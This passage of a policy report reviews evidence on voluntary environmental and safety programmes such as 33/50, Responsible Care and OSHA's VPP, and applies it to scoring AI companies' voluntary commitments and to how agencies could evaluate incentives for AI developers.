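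Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and found that members cut their releases by more than non-members did, after adjusting statistically for the kinds of company that chose to join. Vidovic and a different Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied companies in 19 industry groups and concluded instead that the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 followed a trend independent of the programme. The programme may have attracted some of the heaviest polluters, which often have the most room to cut.

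The second pair, Vidovic and Khanna (2011), compared facilities within the same companies in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* They used 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had all joined, though only some of the facilities had made their own commitment. Making that commitment was not linked to a fall in emissions. Comparing facilities this way removes the effect of differences between companies, but it would miss the effect of a chief executive who joined and then ordered cuts at every site, because those cuts would leave no gap between the facilities.

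Bi and Khanna (2012) re-examined the question in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) count them among those who think such programmes work. Studies may disagree partly because they include different chemicals. An international treaty on the ozone layer was already restricting two of the programme's 17 chemicals. According to Resources (2007), a magazine article by the editors of a book on voluntary programmes, one study that left those two out found that joining led to higher emissions.

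The sceptics seem to have the better case on 33/50, mainly because so much of the reported progress came before the programme began or from companies that didn't take part. But researchers could not settle the matter in 20 years, even with public figures from thousands of factories, which is better data than anyone evaluating an AI incentive will have.

### When membership becomes cover

The chemical industry ran its own scheme, Responsible Care, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main trade association started the programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes more than 100 management practices in the programme, none of which set a level of pollution.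 Each company graded itself once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than the rest of the industry, according to results published in 2000. Pollution was falling across the industry, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the program look successful.

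*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) repeated the test on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. To account for selection, it used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, because those companies had joined for other reasons and then had to adopt the programme. Plants whose owners took part produced 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equals between three and four years of reductions.

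King and Lenox suggest two ways a safety programme could do this. Shared membership makes companies look alike, so the public cannot single out the worst, and after an accident a company can cite its membership as proof that it took care. Neither study shows that managers thought this way, but an agreement like the White House Accord clearly carries this risk, because any signatory can cite it.

The nuclear industry's self-regulation had stronger government backing. Its association twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care later made independent certification compulsory, in 2005 according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Certification addresses the problem of companies grading themselves, but it does much less about missing targets if the certifier checks only that a company has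 a management system.

### A flag for safe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs Voluntary Protection Programs, which let workplaces that meet OSHA's standards fly a special flag. Arbel cites the programs as evidence that prestige works as an incentive, because members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages.

That comparison is weak evidence of what the flag achieves, because OSHA admits sites to the top level only if their injury rates are already below average. Suppose half the sites in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have six, so the average is four. If OSHA admits only the first half, members are 50% below average before the programme has had any effect. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office criticised OSHA for failing to ensure that only qualified sites took part and for not properly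 assessing whether the programme worked.

A better test would track injuries at each site before and after it joined, and compare them with injuries at sites that narrowly missed admission. The programme might still pass this test, since preparing to apply could itself lead managers to fix hazards.

### Which features went with real change

The EPA's programme for metal finishers, which ran from 1998 to 2002, had most of the features reformers ask for. It set numerical goals, such as halving the metals released to air and water. An independent centre tracked each member's progress every year, and members got free technical help. The industry also faced the threat of a strict new rule on waste water. Brouhle and colleagues still found no robust evidence that joining the programme reduced emissions. A greater threat of regulation, as they measured it, was associated with lower emissions among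 both members and non-members.

This gives some support to holding regulation in reserve. It also shows how an evaluation can mislead. A threat that covers a whole industry changes everyone's behaviour, so comparing members with non-members will show no effect even if the policy works. In 2003 the final rule exempted metal finishers altogether, although there was no good evidence that the industry's voluntary programme had achieved anything.

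Resources reviewed energy and climate programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, and estimated that most had effects of around 5% and none above 10%. Stronger incentives brought in many more companies but only slightly changed what each one did. Denmark had one of the firmest schemes. It refunded almost all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive companies that agreed to an independently verified energy audit and carried out every measure that would pay for itself quickly enough. A company that broke the agreement had to repay the whole refund. Analysts estimated savings of 2% to 8%, though the higher figure came from only a few companies.

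Nicole Darnall and her colleague Sides pooled nine studies and also found disappointing results. Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008) quotes Darnall explaining that some members took the credit without adhering to the goals, and that companies outside the schemes sometimes had stronger goals. Andrew King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have outside pressure and a clear, impartial check on compliance. The metal finishers' case shows that these two features may not be enough.

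### How far this carries over to AI

These studies are more useful for predicting how an AI incentive might fail than how much it would achieve. Members of 33/50 got a certificate, so officials can learn little from that program about the effect of a faster power connection worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A factory that switches to a safer solvent also doesn't risk losing its market to a rival within months, as an AI developer might. But self-grading and vague goals should cause the same trouble in any industry.

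The small number of frontier developers also makes it hard to show a statistically significant effect. If three of five developers joined a scheme and those three improved most, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten. Researchers usually require a probability below one in 20 to call a result significant, so even a perfect ranking would not be enough.

An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by comparing practices instead of companies. If a grant pays for securing model weights but not for incident reporting, and both improve equally, something other than the grant is probably responsible. GAO made the same kind of comparison using the chemicals outside 33/50. An agency could also start the scheme for different developers at different times, in random order, and check whether each one changes its practices when its turn comes.

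A single act that can be traced to a government measure is sometimes better evidence than any comparison. For example, Anthropic trained a classifier in response to the June 2026 export controls, whereas a rise in the company's average safety score could have had many causes.

### Scores for AI companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most detailed measurement so far and covers 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The table gives the average for each commitment and the scores of four large developers.

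| Commitment | All 16 | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reporting what models can and cannot do | 64% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 100% |
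| Using AI on major social problems | 35% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The paper's summary gives the last average as 17% because it scores Palantir at zero for protecting weights, while the table scores it at 100%. The first average is inflated because companies that make no images or audio passed automatically. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84%.

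These scores do not show whether the commitments changed anything, because the researchers did not score companies that had refused to sign, or the signatories' practices before July 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business already fitted the promises better, which would be selection bias again. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but any company selling a product would do that without a commitment.

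The wording of the commitments also made them hard to score. Two people scored each question separately and gave different scores about a quarter of the time, partly because it was unclear what a promise such as "protecting children" required. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence would be enough to show they were met, and that companies report after six months on what they did.

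### Publishing a policy and following it

A zero on this scorecard means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its model weights well and still score zero because it hasn't disclosed how, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A score can also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

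Developers can do far less than they announce. Arbel claims, for example, that OpenAI gave its safety team far less computing power than it had promised. Only records of who used the chips could confirm this.

Measures of the next set of promises have the same limit. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which center on safety frameworks. METR's count of published frameworks and researchers' grades of them cover only the documents and do not show whether a developer ran the tests it described or held back a model that failed them.

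In 2026 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compared six arrangements for overseeing AI and called the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design. One author made all the ratings, which assess the arrangements rather than what developers did. The White House scores stop in December 2024, before California required large developers to follow their published frameworks. An evaluator of a newer incentive should not credit it with work that this law already requires.

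### A working list for evaluators

An agency should decide how it will judge an incentive before it pays anyone. If officials choose the measure afterwards, they will be tempted to pick one that improved.

1. Record the baseline. Ask for the facts of each developer's last three releases, including days of outside access, the number of people working on safety and the number who can copy the weights. Collect them before announcing the incentive, because a developer expecting a grant could put off improvements in order to show faster progress later. Note what each developer has already planned, promised or become legally bound to do.
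2. Choose the comparison. Use developers outside the scheme if any are similar enough. Otherwise compare rewarded practices with unrewarded ones at the same developer, or stagger the start dates.
3. Count acts that leave a record. Useful ones are the dates of access, the version tested, the changes a developer made after a severe finding, and any release it delayed. For incidents, count how many the developer reported before somebody else discovered them. A rise in reports may mean more honesty, so don't treat it as a failure by itself.
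4. Look for ways around the condition. The table lists four, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign of failure | What to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed spending | Whether the same people are doing the same work under a new budget heading | The company has reorganised its teams |
| Thinner disclosure | Which items from earlier reports are missing, using a fixed list | Publishing the details would help attackers |
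| Releases just below a threshold | How many models fall just under it and just over it, and what the developer originally planned | A cheaper training method |
| Rushed reviews | Reviewer days and findings per model, especially when several reviews are open at once | Better tools or safer models |

Suppose nine models use computing power within 10% of a threshold, and eight fall below it. If models were equally likely to fall on either side, at least eight of the nine would fall below it about 2% of the time. With so few models a year, officials may wait a long time for a pattern that clear, so the developer's original plans are usually better evidence.

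The agency should end an incentive if a comparison with other developers suggests that grantees would have changed at least as much without it. Before doing so, it should check that the other developers were not copying the grantees. It should also end an incentive that works but costs too much. In the example at the start of this section, $5 million for each extra day of access is hard to defend if the same money would pay a team of independent evaluators for a year.

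Tightening the rules makes more sense when the incentive has a real effect but developers are evading it. If developers relabel other spending as safety work, the agency should narrow the list of eligible work. If models cluster below a computing threshold, it should add a capability test. If a developer hides a severe finding, the agency should recover the money and recheck everything else that developer has reported.

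An agency may also have reason to stop paying developers to meet a condition once all the main ones meet it easily and at low cost. A legislature can then make the condition compulsory, and the agency can spend the money on something those developers are not yet doing.
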